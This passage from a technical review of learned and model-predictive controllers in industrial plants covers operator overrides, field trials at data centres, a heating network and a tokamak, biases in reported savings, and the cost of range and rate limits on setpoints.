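In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, human-factors engineer Dave Strobhar contrasts two operators who worked on the same type of unit. Advanced process control, or APC, is industry's name for MPC and similar layers above the PID loops. When a cooling fan's belt broke, one operator knew that the APC would respond to the rising temperature by cutting the feed, and adjusted its model to keep the feed steady. The unit was back to normal within 20 minutes. The other operator could explain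 a cut in feed only by saying that the APC had done it.

### Switching off a controller that works

Operators also veto controllers that are working properly. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators switched it to manual. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues) reports that some operators may turn MPC off whenever they don't understand a move and leave it off for the rest of the shift, while others may give it all responsibility and blame it for every problem.

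In their example from a paper machine, two steam pressures control two moisture readings. When one pressure reaches its limit, MPC lets the first reading fall below its setpoint because that brings the second one closer to target. This is the right compromise, but an operator used to separate loops may think the controller has overreacted.

Learned controllers can cause the same confusion. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) notes that even a good policy may run a plant so differently from the familiar rules that operators are less willing to accept it. Brian Ashcraft, an engineer at Dow, told Chemical Processing that operators who can't explain what a controller is doing are "obligated to turn it off", because their job is to keep the plant safe and running.

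Operators can also leave a controller on but tighten its limits until it can do little. Boder's *Switching off* describes a refinery where the optimiser had been off for quite a while. Operators had gradually tightened the limits on most of the flows, temperatures and pressures until the optimiser had nothing left to adjust. Boder, a consultant with 39 years in the field, has seen this problem with such controllers more often than any other. If operators narrowed the tank's setpoint range from 65–75 °C to 69.5–70.5 °C, the learned controller could run all day with a tenth of its original range.

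Published utilisation figures for industrial MPC are patchy. In 2006, Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* gave average uptimes of 86% from a Shell survey and 77% from a study of ethylene plants. It also estimated that 25% of MPC applications fail within months and another 40% within about three years. Control Global's *Plan ahead for APC maintenance* (2020) says that about 65% of APC projects end up switched off in their second and third years if nobody maintains their models regularly. This figure is probably not independent evidence, because the article cites the 2006 one, whose 25% and 40% add up to 65%. McKinsey's *The potential of advanced process controls in energy and materials* reports cases in which companies had activated or optimised less than 10% of their installed APC systems.

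None of these figures separates operators' vetoes from outdated models, faulty sensors or a lack of maintenance staff. Uptime is also a poor measure of value, as Dhaliwal argues in *Making APC Work*, because a controller can be on and achieve very little. For example, a controller left on with tightly clamped limits would show 100% uptime.

A small set of override data exists for learned controllers. Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, describe policies that choose setpoints in car-industry plants, where their employer, Liveline Technologies, has run such a system since 2023. An operator can override a policy, and PID control then takes over. The company trains several policies at a time and deploys the one with the highest score:

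$$S = 0.3\,\bar{R} + 0.2\,\bar{C}_{pk} - 0.5\,\lvert\bar{\Delta}_{sp}\rvert$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the reward, $\bar{C}_{pk}$ measures how comfortably the product stays within specification, and $\bar{\Delta}_{sp}$ is the average difference between the policy's setpoints and the ones the plant had used. The last term, which penalises departures from established practice, has the largest weight.

In a six-month trial at one plant, the company removed that term. Operators then overrode 23% of the deployed policies, although every policy had met the targets for accuracy and process stability. The trial covered only 15 policies, and 23% of 15 is not a whole number, so the true count was probably three or four. Gu and colleagues give no override rate for policies chosen with the term in place, so its benefit is unknown. The published formula also averages the differences before taking the absolute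 value, so a policy that sets a temperature 5 °C above the usual value half the time and 5 °C below it the other half would incur no penalty, though operators would surely notice.

### What makes a veto usable

Practitioners widely recommend showing operators the reasons for a move. Forbes and colleagues suggest highlighting the constraint that keeps a variable away from its target, which would help in the paper machine example. In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) analysed how operators work with MPC, found that existing displays relied on tables of numbers, and designed a decision-support system for operators. Explanations can also mislead. Heiko Claussen of the software company AspenTech told Chemical Processing that a language model asked to explain a controller would make something up. AspenTech's assistant bases its answers on simulations, but Dow's specialists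 found that it added little to the displays they already had.

Evidence for showing operators the predicted effect of a move is mixed. Forbes and colleagues recommend it, but in the closest experiment, early alarm warnings made the students faster without making them more accurate. Those warnings came only 28 seconds ahead on average. A forecast of where a new setpoint will take the tank over the next 15 minutes would give far more notice and might help more. The forecast should come from a separate model from the learned controller's, because a forecast from the controller's own model will look fine even when that model is wrong.

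A one-step exit from learned control saves time when an operator may have only three minutes left. Google's 2018 system had one, but Gamble and Gao don't report how often operators used it. A single switch also turns off the parts that work, and Boder observes that operators tend to turn off an entire controller when only one part misbehaves. Some MPC packages let engineers divide a large controller into smaller ones, so an operator can switch off the faulty part and keep the rest running.

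The case for not penalising operators who use the veto rests on common sense and a little anecdotal evidence. The plant that went to manual at night suggests that operators use their powers differently when managers are present. *Understanding multi-variable control (and industry’s missing advance process control metric)* (Kern, 2020) proposes measuring how well the automation works by how often operators intervene. If managers also judged operators by that count, operators would be less willing to switch off a bad controller.

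A few sites prevent clamping by locking most of the limits, so operators can do little except switch the controller on or off. Boder sees an advantage in this because each switch-off forces engineers to deal with the cause. But good operators can no longer make small corrections, like the one that kept the feed steady during the fan repair.

Operators also need practice at manual control. Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator training where that is impractical. With a learned setpoint controller, operators could switch it off for half an hour per shift and choose the setpoints themselves. This would test the switch to manual setpoints and keep operators' judgement in use, but would lose about 6% of the savings with eight-hour shifts.

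## What have other live installations gained, and under which limits?

Outside the two Google-related projects, few groups have run learned controllers on working equipment and published how they did it. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that cooled two server rooms in a commercial data centre in China. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot in one of the company's data-centre regions. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* analyses a trial on the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller for the plasma in DIII-D, a tokamak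 in San Diego.

Both data centres report savings of roughly 14–21% on part of their cooling equipment. On most measures, the factory's learned controller did worse than the rules it replaced. On the tokamak, two of three plasmas in the main comparison lasted to their planned end, and a range limit contributed to the loss of the third.

### What each learned controller wrote

| Plant | What the learned controller wrote | A true setpoint? | Decision interval | Published limits | Fallback |
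|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre in China | Fan speed and valve opening of up to 11 cooling units | No | 5 minutes | Each command averages five outputs | None described |
| Meta data centres | Supply airflow | Yes | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Factory heating network | On or off and one of two preset temperatures for three heat producers; charge, idle or discharge for a storage tank | Partly | 3 minutes | The preset temperatures; a 3-hour minimum run for two machines | Rules take over when the buffer tank is too hot or too cold |
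| DIII-D tokamak | Total beam power and plasma shape | Shape yes, power partly | Not stated; predicts 25 milliseconds ahead | A lower bound on beam power, value unpublished | None described |

The Chinese system has no regulatory loop between the learned controller and the equipment, so it is evidence about learned cooling control in general more than about setpoints. Averaging does some of the smoothing that a loop would otherwise provide. If $a_t$ is the policy's output and $u_t$ the command that reaches the fan or valve, then

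$$u_t - u_{t-1} = \frac{a_t - a_{t-5}}{5}.$$

Outputs run from 0 to 100%, so a command can't move by more than 20 percentage points in five minutes. But a sudden change in the policy's output takes 20 minutes to reach the equipment in full.

The Darmstadt installation gets its heat from a boiler and two combined heat and power units, which burn gas to make heat and electricity. The learned controller had three options for each of four devices, or 81 possible actions. The existing controls still ran the pumps, the valves and the temperature loops. The designers chose preset temperatures for steadier operation, and the paper acknowledges that this limits how much the learned controller can improve.

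On DIII-D, the plasma's shape was an ordinary setpoint, and existing loops adjusted the magnet currents to reach it. Total beam power was closer to an actuator command, and a lower layer divided it among eight heating beams.

*DeepThermal* (2021), a learned system used at four coal-fired power plants in China, recommends combustion settings that operators consult when they adjust the controls. Any gain depends partly on which recommendations the operators follow, so the results can't show how much automatic limits reduce the gain.

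### What they gained

| Plant | Time under learned control | Baseline | Result | Constraint breaches | Reversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre in China | Over 2,000 hours | Default PID loops | 14–21% less cooling-unit energy per unit of server energy | None | Unpublished |
| Meta data centres | Unpublished; the pilot began in 2021 | The building system's airflow rule | 20% less supply-fan energy, 4% less water | None reported | Unpublished |
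| Factory heating network | 3 days | Hand-written rules | 4% higher operating cost | Count unpublished; larger temperature shortfall | Unpublished |
| DIII-D tokamak | A few seconds per plasma | Conventional control in the same session | Fewer disruptions | Two disruptions | None described |

The Chinese percentages apply only to the cooling units, which account for a small part of the electricity use. In the first server room, these units used 4.3–4.4% as much energy as the servers under PID control, and 3.4% when the learned controller ran all of them. The 21% saving for the cooling units therefore equals less than 1% of the servers' energy use. The learned controller mostly slowed the fans and opened the cold-water valves slightly wider. Zhan and colleagues checked that the water temperature and pump speed stayed steady after the controller took over, but they give no figure for the chillers'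 power.

Meta's saving probably required only a modest cut in airflow. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of fan speed, and airflow rises roughly in proportion to speed, so a 20% energy saving needs about

$$1 - 0.8^{1/3} \approx 7\%$$

less air. The cut saves water too on hot, dry days, when the building sprays mist into the incoming air. Meta says that temperatures never left their specification, but it doesn't say how many hours of the pilot that statement covers.

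The Darmstadt trial is the most instructive because the researchers reported that the savings in simulation did not recur on the real network. In a 90-day simulation, the learned controller ran the network for 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 8.8 for the rules, an 18% saving. During three days on the real network, it cost 8.6 cents, against 8.3 for the rules. The supply temperature fell 3.5 °C short of its target, compared with 1.1 °C under the rules. Energy efficiency was also worse, but carbon dioxide emissions were about 1% lower.

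Over a two-day check, the simulation's totals for gas and electricity came within 5% and 6% of the measured values. But a model can get the energy totals nearly right and still reward the wrong decisions. The learned controller left the second heat and power unit off throughout and kept switching the storage tank between charging and discharging. This steadied the network but didn't exploit changes in the electricity price, though doing so was much of the reason for having storage. The controller's inputs included no forecasts of demand or prices.

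Three days can't establish a 4% difference in cost, particularly since the two trials began with the network in different states. A tank that starts warm reduces the heat that has to be bought during the test. The worse supply temperature is harder to dismiss, and a factory manager would care about it first.

### A range limit that the controller had never met

In a tokamak, higher plasma pressure gives more fusion power but can provoke a tearing instability, in which the magnetic surfaces that confine the plasma break. The plasma may then collapse, which engineers call a disruption. Seo and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the likelihood $T$ of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead, and trained the learned controller against it with the reward

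$$R = \begin{cases}\beta_N & \text{if } T < k\\ k - T & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\beta_N$ is a measure of plasma pressure and $k$ is the risk that the designers will accept. Below the threshold, the controller earns more by raising the pressure. Above it, only a lower risk helps.

The researchers trained controllers with $k$ at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and tried each on one plasma. The controllers with the two higher thresholds kept the plasma going until its planned end. The most cautious controller held the predicted risk below 0.2 for the first five seconds, but failed when a large instability struck at 5.5 seconds. The prediction model could have detected the danger 300 milliseconds earlier, and the controller tried to reduce the beam power, but the power was already at its lower bound.

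Operators had set that lower bound on power to keep the plasma from dropping into a state that holds heat less well, but the learned controller had trained without it. A cautious controller reduces power often, so it frequently reaches the bound, and here it had relied on a correction that the bound prevented. Training with the bound might have taught it to change the plasma's shape earlier or to keep some power in reserve. Each threshold was tested on only one plasma, so the ranking of the three settings could be due to chance.

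Seo and colleagues also compare plasmas from before and after learned control began in the session. All but one of the earlier plasmas disrupted. Two of the later ones did, one of them after an unrelated loss of plasma current. However, the earlier group includes plasmas in which tearing began before the learned controller was due to take over. A plasma had to last until the takeover to count as a learned-control run, which biases the comparison in the controller's favour.

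Later machine-learning controllers on DIII-D run inside a common program, described in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025). The program keeps commands between minimum and maximum values, even where lower layers have their own limits. One controller also has a limit on how quickly it can change beam power. If a necessary sensor reading fails, or two controllers issue different commands for the same actuator, the program sends no command. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggest a designated shutdown sequence as a possible future default.

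### How a comparison can mislead

How much a controller saves depends on how badly the plant ran before. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues collect headline savings from studies of building control and warn against comparing them, because the baseline is rule-based control in some studies and a fixed schedule or setpoint in others. The studies also differ in whether they measure savings in energy or in cost.

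The Chinese data centre shows that a learned controller's measured gain depends on the baseline. Under PID control, several fans in the second room ran at almost constant speed for long periods, and the cooling units used about 6.0% as much energy as the servers. The learned controller cut this to 4.85%, a 20% improvement, but the ratio was still higher than the first room's under PID. The rooms have different layouts and loads, so their ratios need not match. Still, ordinary retuning might have saved some of the same energy in the second room, and nobody tested that.

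Repairs before a trial can inflate the result as well. Suppose engineers recalibrate sensors and retune loops to prepare a site, which saves 8%, and the learned controller then saves 5% of what remains. A comparison with last year's bills gives

$$1 - 0.92 \times 0.95 = 12.6\%,$$

most of which the site could have had without any learning. If the incumbent runs on the repaired plant too, the comparison gives the correct 5%.

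Seasons raise a similar problem, because the headline figures from China compare two daytime periods of PID control in early May, 14 hours in all for each room, with learned control on dates as late as November. Zhan and colleagues report better evidence in the same paper. In the second room, the learned controller ran four cooling units for two weeks in June, then PID ran them for the next two weeks, and the learned controller used less energy at every level of server load. They also report a clear drop in energy use within a day or so of the handover in each room that autumn, while server load and water temperature were steady. The saving is therefore probably real, but a single change of controller is weaker evidence than the daily alternation in the BCOOLER trials.

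Meta plots the learned airflow setpoint beside the building system's own value over the same week. This removes the weather from the comparison but may add a bias. The building system's rule uses the temperature of the aisles in front of the servers. If the learned controller supplies less air and the aisles warm up, the rule will set a higher airflow than it would have if it had been controlling the air all along. Meta doesn't explain how it calculated the 20%, so the size of any bias is unknown.

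An analysis can also overstate a learned controller's savings by leaving out hours in which its actions increase energy use. Suppose the learned controller uses 12% less energy than usual for ten hours by letting a building warm up. The existing controller then takes over and uses 20% more than usual for two hours to cool the building again. In units of one normal hour's energy, the first period saves 1.2 and the second uses an extra 0.4, so the net saving over the 12 hours is 6.7%. An analyst who excludes the last two hours would report 12%. The Darmstadt researchers avoided this error by scoring the whole trial, including any time when the rules had taken over.

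Finally, successful trials are more likely to be published. A field trial of a house heating system suggests how much this could matter. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) tested a learned controller and an MPC controller, each of which chose the thermostat setpoint of an occupied house for a month. Compared with a constant setpoint, and after adjustment for the weather, the learned controller saved 20.9% of the heat pump's energy (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 38.3%) and MPC saved 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9%). These intervals are so wide that the trial doesn't show which controller was better.

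The learned controller's interval implies a standard error of about nine percentage points. If ten such houses each tried a controller that saved nothing, and a journal published only the best result, that result would show an average saving of about 14%. Larger plants and longer trials have less noise, but most of the favourable figures come from organisations with an interest in them. Meta reported on its own buildings, and Global Data Solutions supported the Chinese experiments, part-funded the study and employs four of its authors.

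### Savings while active and savings overall

Even an accurate saving may apply only to the hours when the learned controller was running. If it saves 12% while active and is active 70% of the time, the overall saving is

$$0.12 \times 0.70 = 8.4\%,$$

provided that the load is even. When the load varies, the correct weight is the share of the plant's normal energy use that falls in the active hours. Suppose the controller is off for the hottest 30% of hours, which account for 45% of the energy. The overall saving falls to $0.12 \times 0.55 = 6.6\%$. If it is off on mild nights that account for only 15%, the saving is 10.2%.

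The first pattern is more worrying because hot weather and heavy load push a plant towards its constraints and make reversion more likely. None of the four installations has a published figure for the share of time its learned controller was available. The 2,000 hours in China cover at most about a quarter of 2024 for either room, but they were planned experiments, so the controller's absence for the rest of the year is not evidence about its reliability.

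### Has anyone varied the limits?

No test at these installations changed only a setpoint's range limit or rate limit and measured the effect, though a few came close.

Zhan and colleagues varied how much of the plant the learned controller ran. The data centre's operator at first allowed it only four cooling units per room, then six, then all of them. In separate tests with anything from one unit to all of them, efficiency rose with the number of units controlled. This suggests that restricting a learned controller to part of a plant reduces the efficiency gain, probably because the units affect one another's air. But the tests in the first room ran for only three hours on each of seven mornings, so differences between days could account for some of the trend.

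The same group varied a safety setting in a small test room with 22 servers. There the learned controller did write a setpoint, the temperature of the air entering the cooling unit, and the reward contained a penalty for letting the cold aisle get too warm. Raising that penalty had no consistent effect:

| Penalty for a warm aisle | Cooling energy as a share of server energy, low load | The same, high load |
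|---|---|---|
| Default | 29.66% | 26.89% |
| Five times the default | 29.37% | 27.50% |
| Ten times the default | 30.95% | 26.05% |

The temperature stayed below its threshold in every run. Each figure comes from six hours of operation, and the differences look like noise. If the default penalty was already enough to keep the aisle cool, a larger one would have had little effect. The three thresholds on DIII-D were also a test of caution, but they changed the controller's target, not the beam's lower bound.

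Operators have reason not to experiment with limits. Meta (2022) warns that a single miscalculation in a live data centre could cause a loss of power, and tests its control policies in a simulator instead. But an operator could run a trial within the approved range by alternating daily between the existing range limit and a narrower one, and measuring how much of the saving disappears.

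## How much benefit do the limits give up?

Without a field trial that varies only the limits, estimates of the benefit they give up come from calculation and simulation. These estimates depend on the source of the possible gain, because a controller that adjusts only setpoints can't achieve all of it.

### Three parts of the possible gain

Suppose a plant's extra cost grows with the square of the distance between a measurement $y$ and its best value $y^*$. If $y^*$ is constant, the average extra cost splits exactly into two parts:

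$$\text{average of } c\,(y-y^*)^2 \;=\; c\,(\bar y-y^*)^2 + c\,\sigma^2$$

Here $\bar y$ and $\sigma$ are the measurement's average and standard deviation, and $c$ is a constant for how sharply the cost rises. The first part is the cost of the wrong steady operating point, which a better setpoint removes. The second is the cost of variation around the setpoint, which depends mostly on the regulatory loops.

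If the heated tank should be at 70 °C but averages 73 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the extra cost is $9 + 1 = 10$ in units of $c$, and a better setpoint can remove 90% of it. If the incumbent already averages 70.5 °C with the same standard deviation, the extra cost is 1.25, and a better setpoint can remove 20% of it. A learned controller therefore has less to gain when it replaces a good incumbent, and removing most of the remaining cost requires better control loops.

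When the best value moves, the plant also loses money during transitions. In slides for a process-control workshop, Jäschke lists operations where it makes sense to optimise transitions as well as steady states. They include batch processes, energy storage, cyclic operation, and continuous plants that often change product grade.

A simulated house in Indiana shows how much transitions can matter. *Scalable Supervisory HVAC Control for Linear Objectives* (Dierking, Khabbazi and colleagues, 2026) tested two simple programs that chose the thermostat setpoint during a summer week. One let the temperature rise while the house was empty. The other also used electricity prices and the house's thermal time constant, so it could cool the house just before prices rose. The benchmark was an optimal controller with a perfect model and perfect forecasts.

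With a flat electricity price, both programs saved $1.15 on a bill of about $25.60, slightly more than the benchmark's $1.00, because they let the house get a little too warm. Most of the saving came from the wider temperature range allowed when the house was empty. With prices that varied by time of day, the first program saved $0.56, the second $2.03 and the benchmark $2.35. About three quarters of the possible saving therefore depended on timing, and the second program, a setpoint program with two estimated parameters, achieved most of that part. This is a favourable case for setpoint control, because a house warms slowly and the simulation assumed that the equipment tracked setpoints perfectly up to its capacity.

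### Why variation keeps a setpoint away from its best value

When it is profitable to run close to a constraint, such as a customer's minimum purity, the setpoint still needs a margin for variation. Process engineers call this margin quality giveaway. If the variation is normally distributed, a margin of 1.645 standard deviations ($1.645\,\sigma$) keeps breaches to 5% of the time.

Better regulatory control reduces $\sigma$, which allows the average to move closer to the limit. Muske and Finegan, in *Analysis of a Class of Statistical Techniques for Estimating the Economic Benefit*, derive the size of the move when the share of time in breach stays the same:

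$$\Delta \bar y = \left(1-\frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{old}}}\right)(y_{\text{limit}}-\bar y_{\text{old}})$$

Halving the standard deviation closes half the gap, but halving the variance closes only 29% of it, because the standard deviation then falls by a factor of $\sqrt 2$. Proposals for new control systems commonly assume one or the other, so a promised "50% reduction" can mean quite different savings.

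Muske and Finegan tested the formula on a real distillation column that concentrated ethanol to at least 74% by weight. Under the old control, the concentration averaged 79.82%, with a standard deviation of 2.495 percentage points. The new control cut the standard deviation to 0.263 points, and the average fell to 74.54%, compared with the 74.62% the formula had predicted. The product was below the limit in 4.2% of samples before the change and 4.3% after. The 4.3% represents only about two samples below the limit, because it comes from 90 minutes of data sampled every two minutes.

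If a supervisor had only lowered the old system's purity target to 74.54%, with its variation unchanged, the purity would have been below the limit roughly 41% of the time. This estimate assumes a normal distribution, which the purity did not follow. The old pressure loop was poorly tuned, and an operator set the ratio of product to feed by hand. In the new system, a controller adjusted the target for that ratio automatically from a density measurement. This is also setpoint adjustment, and it helped because the product's composition responded quickly. A supervisor can reduce only variation that is slow compared with its own decisions and the loop below it.

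Control Global's *Extending Process Control Benefits Analysis Tips* points out that operators may add a margin for reasons unrelated to variation, such as a past incident or not knowing what caution costs. It suggests that removing this margin may be worth more than reducing variation. A learned supervisor could recover that money without changing the loops, unless its range limit preserves the same margin.

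### What a range limit costs

Let the old setpoint be a distance $d$ from the best one, and let the range limit allow a move of $b$ towards it, with $b \le d$. With a quadratic cost, the extra cost falls from $c\,d^2$ to $c\,(d-b)^2$. The share of the possible gain that the supervisor captures is

$$\frac{c\,d^2-c\,(d-b)^2}{c\,d^2} = 1-\left(1-\frac{b}{d}\right)^2.$$

Moving the setpoint half the distance to the optimum therefore yields 75% of the gain. The first degree brings the largest gain because the cost curve is steepest far from the optimum.

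When the best point lies at an operating constraint, the cost may fall linearly up to that point. For example, each tenth of a point of excess purity might waste the same amount of energy. The captured share of the benefit is then $b/d$, so moving half the distance captures only 50%.

Both results assume a fixed optimum. If the best setpoint varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anywhere within $\pm d$ of the old one, a range of $\pm b$ captures $1-(1-b/d)^3$ of the gain under a quadratic cost. On many days the optimum is inside the range, and the limit gives up none of the gain.

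| Permitted move as a share of $d$ | Quadratic cost, fixed optimum | Linear cost, optimum at a constraint | Quadratic cost, optimum varies within $\pm d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 10% | 27% |
| 25% | 44% | 25% | 58% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 88% |
| 75% | 94% | 75% | 98% |
| 90% | 99% | 90% | 99.9% |

If operators narrow the tank's setpoint range from 65–75 °C to 69.5–70.5 °C and the best setpoint is 75 °C, the supervisor keeps between 10% and 19% of the benefit. A moderate limit gives up much less, unless the plant's profit comes from operating at a constraint.

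The average also doesn't show when the losses occur. When the optimum varies and the range is half as wide as the optimum's spread, the limits give up 12% of the gain, all of it on days when the optimum is outside the range. In a cooling plant, those are probably days of unusual weather.

### Which limit should an operator relax first?

The formulas require $d$, which nobody knows exactly before trying other setpoints. But an engineer can still ask what a small relaxation of each limit would be worth. Economists call this the limit's shadow price. It is the rate at which the lowest achievable cost falls as the limit moves outwards. For the quadratic cost it is

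$$\lambda = 2c\,(d-b),$$

which shrinks to zero as the limit reaches the optimum. A limit that the supervisor never reaches has a shadow price of zero, and relaxing it gains nothing.

Suppose a cooling plant has two binding limits. For the first, $c$ is 0.4 kW per °C squared, the optimum is 5 °C away and the limit allows a move of 2 °C, so the shadow price is 2.4 kW per °C. For the second, power falls linearly as the limit is relaxed, and the shadow price is a constant 2.2 kW per °C. Although the first limit has the higher shadow price, relaxing it by a full degree saves only $0.4\,(3^2-2^2) = 2.0$ kW, because its shadow price falls as it is relaxed. A degree on the second saves 2.2 kW. The number of hours each limit binds matters even more. If the first binds for 1,000 hours a year and the second for 4,000, the extra degree saves 2 MWh a year on the first and 8.8 MWh on the second.

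Shadow prices can also be used to estimate the value of retuning a loop. If the second limit is an operating constraint with a margin of $1.645\,\sigma$, cutting $\sigma$ from 1 °C to 0.5 °C lets the setpoint move 0.8 °C closer to the unchanged constraint and saves about 1.8 kW.

An optimiser with an explicit model usually produces shadow prices as a by-product. A learned controller that scores candidate actions, such as BCOOLER, does not, but engineers could estimate them by relaxing one limit slightly in the software, without applying the result, and comparing the best predicted score with the best under the existing limit. The estimate could be badly wrong, however, because the networks may have no training data from beyond the limit.

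A shadow price measures the benefit of relaxing a limit but not the harm that the limit prevents, so operators need to compare the two. The limit that keeps a compressor from overheating may well have the highest shadow price in the plant. A high shadow price is still a good reason to check that the limit is correct. Some of BCOOLER's written constraints prohibited actions that the incumbent already took.

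### What a rate limit costs

Suppose the best setpoint swings by $A$ either side of its average in a sine wave that repeats every $P$ hours. It moves fastest as it passes the average, at a rate of

$$\frac{2\pi A}{P}.$$

A temperature swing of ±3 °C over 24 hours requires a rate of at most 0.79 °C an hour, while the same swing over 30 minutes requires up to about 38 °C an hour. The tank's rate limit of 0.2 °C a minute, or 12 °C an hour, is about 15 times the rate the daily swing requires, but less than a third of the rate the half-hour swing requires.

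The loop itself also limits what the supervisor can gain. If the supervisor always sends the current best setpoint to a first-order loop with time constant $\tau$, and the cost is quadratic in the water temperature, the share of the gain it captures is

$$\frac{1}{1+(2\pi\tau/P)^2}.$$

The table applies this to the tank, with a time constant of ten minutes. A value of zero means the result is no better than leaving the setpoint at its average.

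| Length of one swing of ±3 °C | Fastest rate needed | Gain captured, no rate limit | Gain captured, limit of 12 °C an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.79 °C an hour | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 4 hours | 4.7 °C an hour | 94% | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 38 °C an hour | 19% | −23% |

The negative figure means that the supervisor does worse than a constant setpoint would. The rate limit delays the half-hour swing by five minutes, and the loop delays it by more than another five, so the water is warming for much of the time when it should be cooling. A supervisor that knew the swing in advance could start each move earlier and avoid some of this loss, but for most plants it would be simpler to leave such fast changes to the loops.

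For daily changes in weather or electricity prices, a sensible rate limit therefore gives up very little of the benefit. Sudden price changes are harder to handle under such a limit. Dierking and colleagues tried 2,500 combinations of the time constant and the permitted rate of temperature change in their price-aware program. The savings barely depended on the time constant but were more sensitive to the permitted rate, which limited how quickly the program could cool the house before a price rise. None of the combinations cost more than a constant setpoint.

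### Economic MPC against two layers

Economic MPC minimises the plant's operating cost directly, whereas ordinary MPC tracks a setpoint supplied by a higher layer. Comparing the two gives some idea of what a plant loses by separating economic decisions from fast control.

Rawlings (2011), in *Optimizing Process Economic Performance with Model Based Control*, lists four drawbacks of the usual two-layer arrangement:

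- The layers may use inconsistent models.
- Engineers may need to fit the lower layer's linear model again when the setpoint changes.
- The lower layer may not be much faster than the upper one.
- The lower layer has no information about costs.

The arrangement is also slow when the upper layer uses a steady-state model, because that layer must wait for the plant to settle before it optimises. *Online optimizing control* gives the minimum reaction time to a disturbance as the plant's settling time plus the regulatory layer's. If the plant takes four hours to settle and the regulatory layer takes 30 minutes, the plant spends at least four and a half hours away from its new optimum. A learned controller does not have to wait if it has learned how the plant behaves while its state is changing.

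The losses in simulations vary but are mostly small. In *Machine learning-based hybrid dynamic modeling and economic predictive control of carbon capture* (2025), economic MPC ran a ship's carbon-capture plant for about 8% less than MPC that tracked setpoints. It cost $0.262 a second, compared with $0.285, including fuel and a tax on the carbon dioxide that escaped. *Sensitivity-based dynamic performance assessment for model predictive control with Gaussian noise* (2022) found economic MPC about 1% better in one set of tests and tracking MPC about 1% better in another.

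A reactor study gives a more direct estimate of how much of the benefit remains when a controller tracks a target. *Periodic optimal control of nonlinear constrained systems using economic model predictive control* (2020) compared three controllers with steady operation under changing conditions. Economic MPC improved performance by 3.4% and tracking MPC by 2.9%, so tracking captured about 85% of the gain. The third design, which required the plant to repeat a fixed cycle, improved performance by only 0.9%, so that requirement gave up far more of the gain than tracking a target did.

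Ferramosca, Gonzalez and Limon (2015), in *Economic optimality in MPC*, tested four types of MPC on a simulated polymer reactor whose prices changed twice. The controllers differed mainly in how they moved between operating points. After the second price change, the tracking controller failed to reach its setpoint and settled at a point that was clearly not the cheapest. It had minimised the distance to the setpoint, but a nearby point can still be expensive. A range limit that keeps one of several coordinated setpoints from reaching its best value could cause the same problem, because the best values of the others may then change too.

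Economic MPC takes longer to compute. In that study it averaged 0.139 seconds per decision, compared with 0.023 for tracking. In a master's thesis at McMaster University, Eskandari (2017) simulated two chemical processes. In the first, economic MPC earned slightly more than the two-layer designs under every disturbance tested but took at least ten times as long to compute. In the second, it took at least 100 times as long.

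These results suggest that separating the layers usually raises operating cost by a few per cent or less, provided that the upper layer updates its targets well. That can still be a large part of what a supervisor might save. If the best possible saving is 10% of operating cost, losing 3% of operating cost removes nearly a third of that saving. The comparisons are also simulations with MPC as the lower layer, and separate PID loops would probably follow a moving target less well.

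### Setpoints that need little adjustment

In self-optimising control, engineers look for measurements, or combinations of measurements, that they can hold at constant setpoints with little loss when conditions change. The loss is the difference between the actual cost and the lowest possible cost under the same conditions.

Suppose a cooling plant's best condenser-water temperature rises by 0.9 °C for each degree that the outdoor temperature rises, and the outdoor temperature swings by ±3 °C. The optimum then swings by ±2.7 °C, so with a constant water-temperature setpoint and a quadratic cost, the average loss is $2.7^2/2 \approx 3.6$ in units of $c$. If the loop instead holds the difference between the water and outdoor temperatures constant, the water temperature stays within 0.3 °C of its optimum. The average loss falls to $0.3^2/2 = 0.045$, about 1% of the previous figure, without any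 action by a supervisor.

The choice of controlled variable also affects how much benefit a range limit gives up. A learned controller that can move the water-temperature setpoint by only ±0.5 °C recovers about 41% of the loss. With the same limit on the temperature-difference setpoint, it can recover all of the loss, because it never needs to move that setpoint by more than ±0.3 °C. However, controlling the temperature difference means that an error in the outdoor sensor also moves the water temperature.

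The method can also show how much of a learned controller's saving requires learning. BCOOLER saved energy partly by lowering the condenser-water setpoint, which the incumbent controller held constant. A rule that tied the setpoint to the weather might have achieved some of the same saving, but the trials did not test one.

Good controlled variables can be hard to find. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the controlled variable as an adjustable function of the plant's measurements and uses reinforcement learning in its design. The learning happens before operation, and an ordinary loop then holds the variable at a constant setpoint. *Generalized Global Self-Optimizing Control for Chemical Processes* (2026) gives conditions under which perfect variables exist, meaning that holding them at constant setpoints makes steady operation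 optimal under every feasible disturbance. The theory does not cover transitions, which a constant setpoint does not optimise.

### Widening the limits in stages

Operators can start with a narrow range and widen it as evidence accumulates, as Google intended to do. But operating within a narrow range produces little evidence about what happens outside it.

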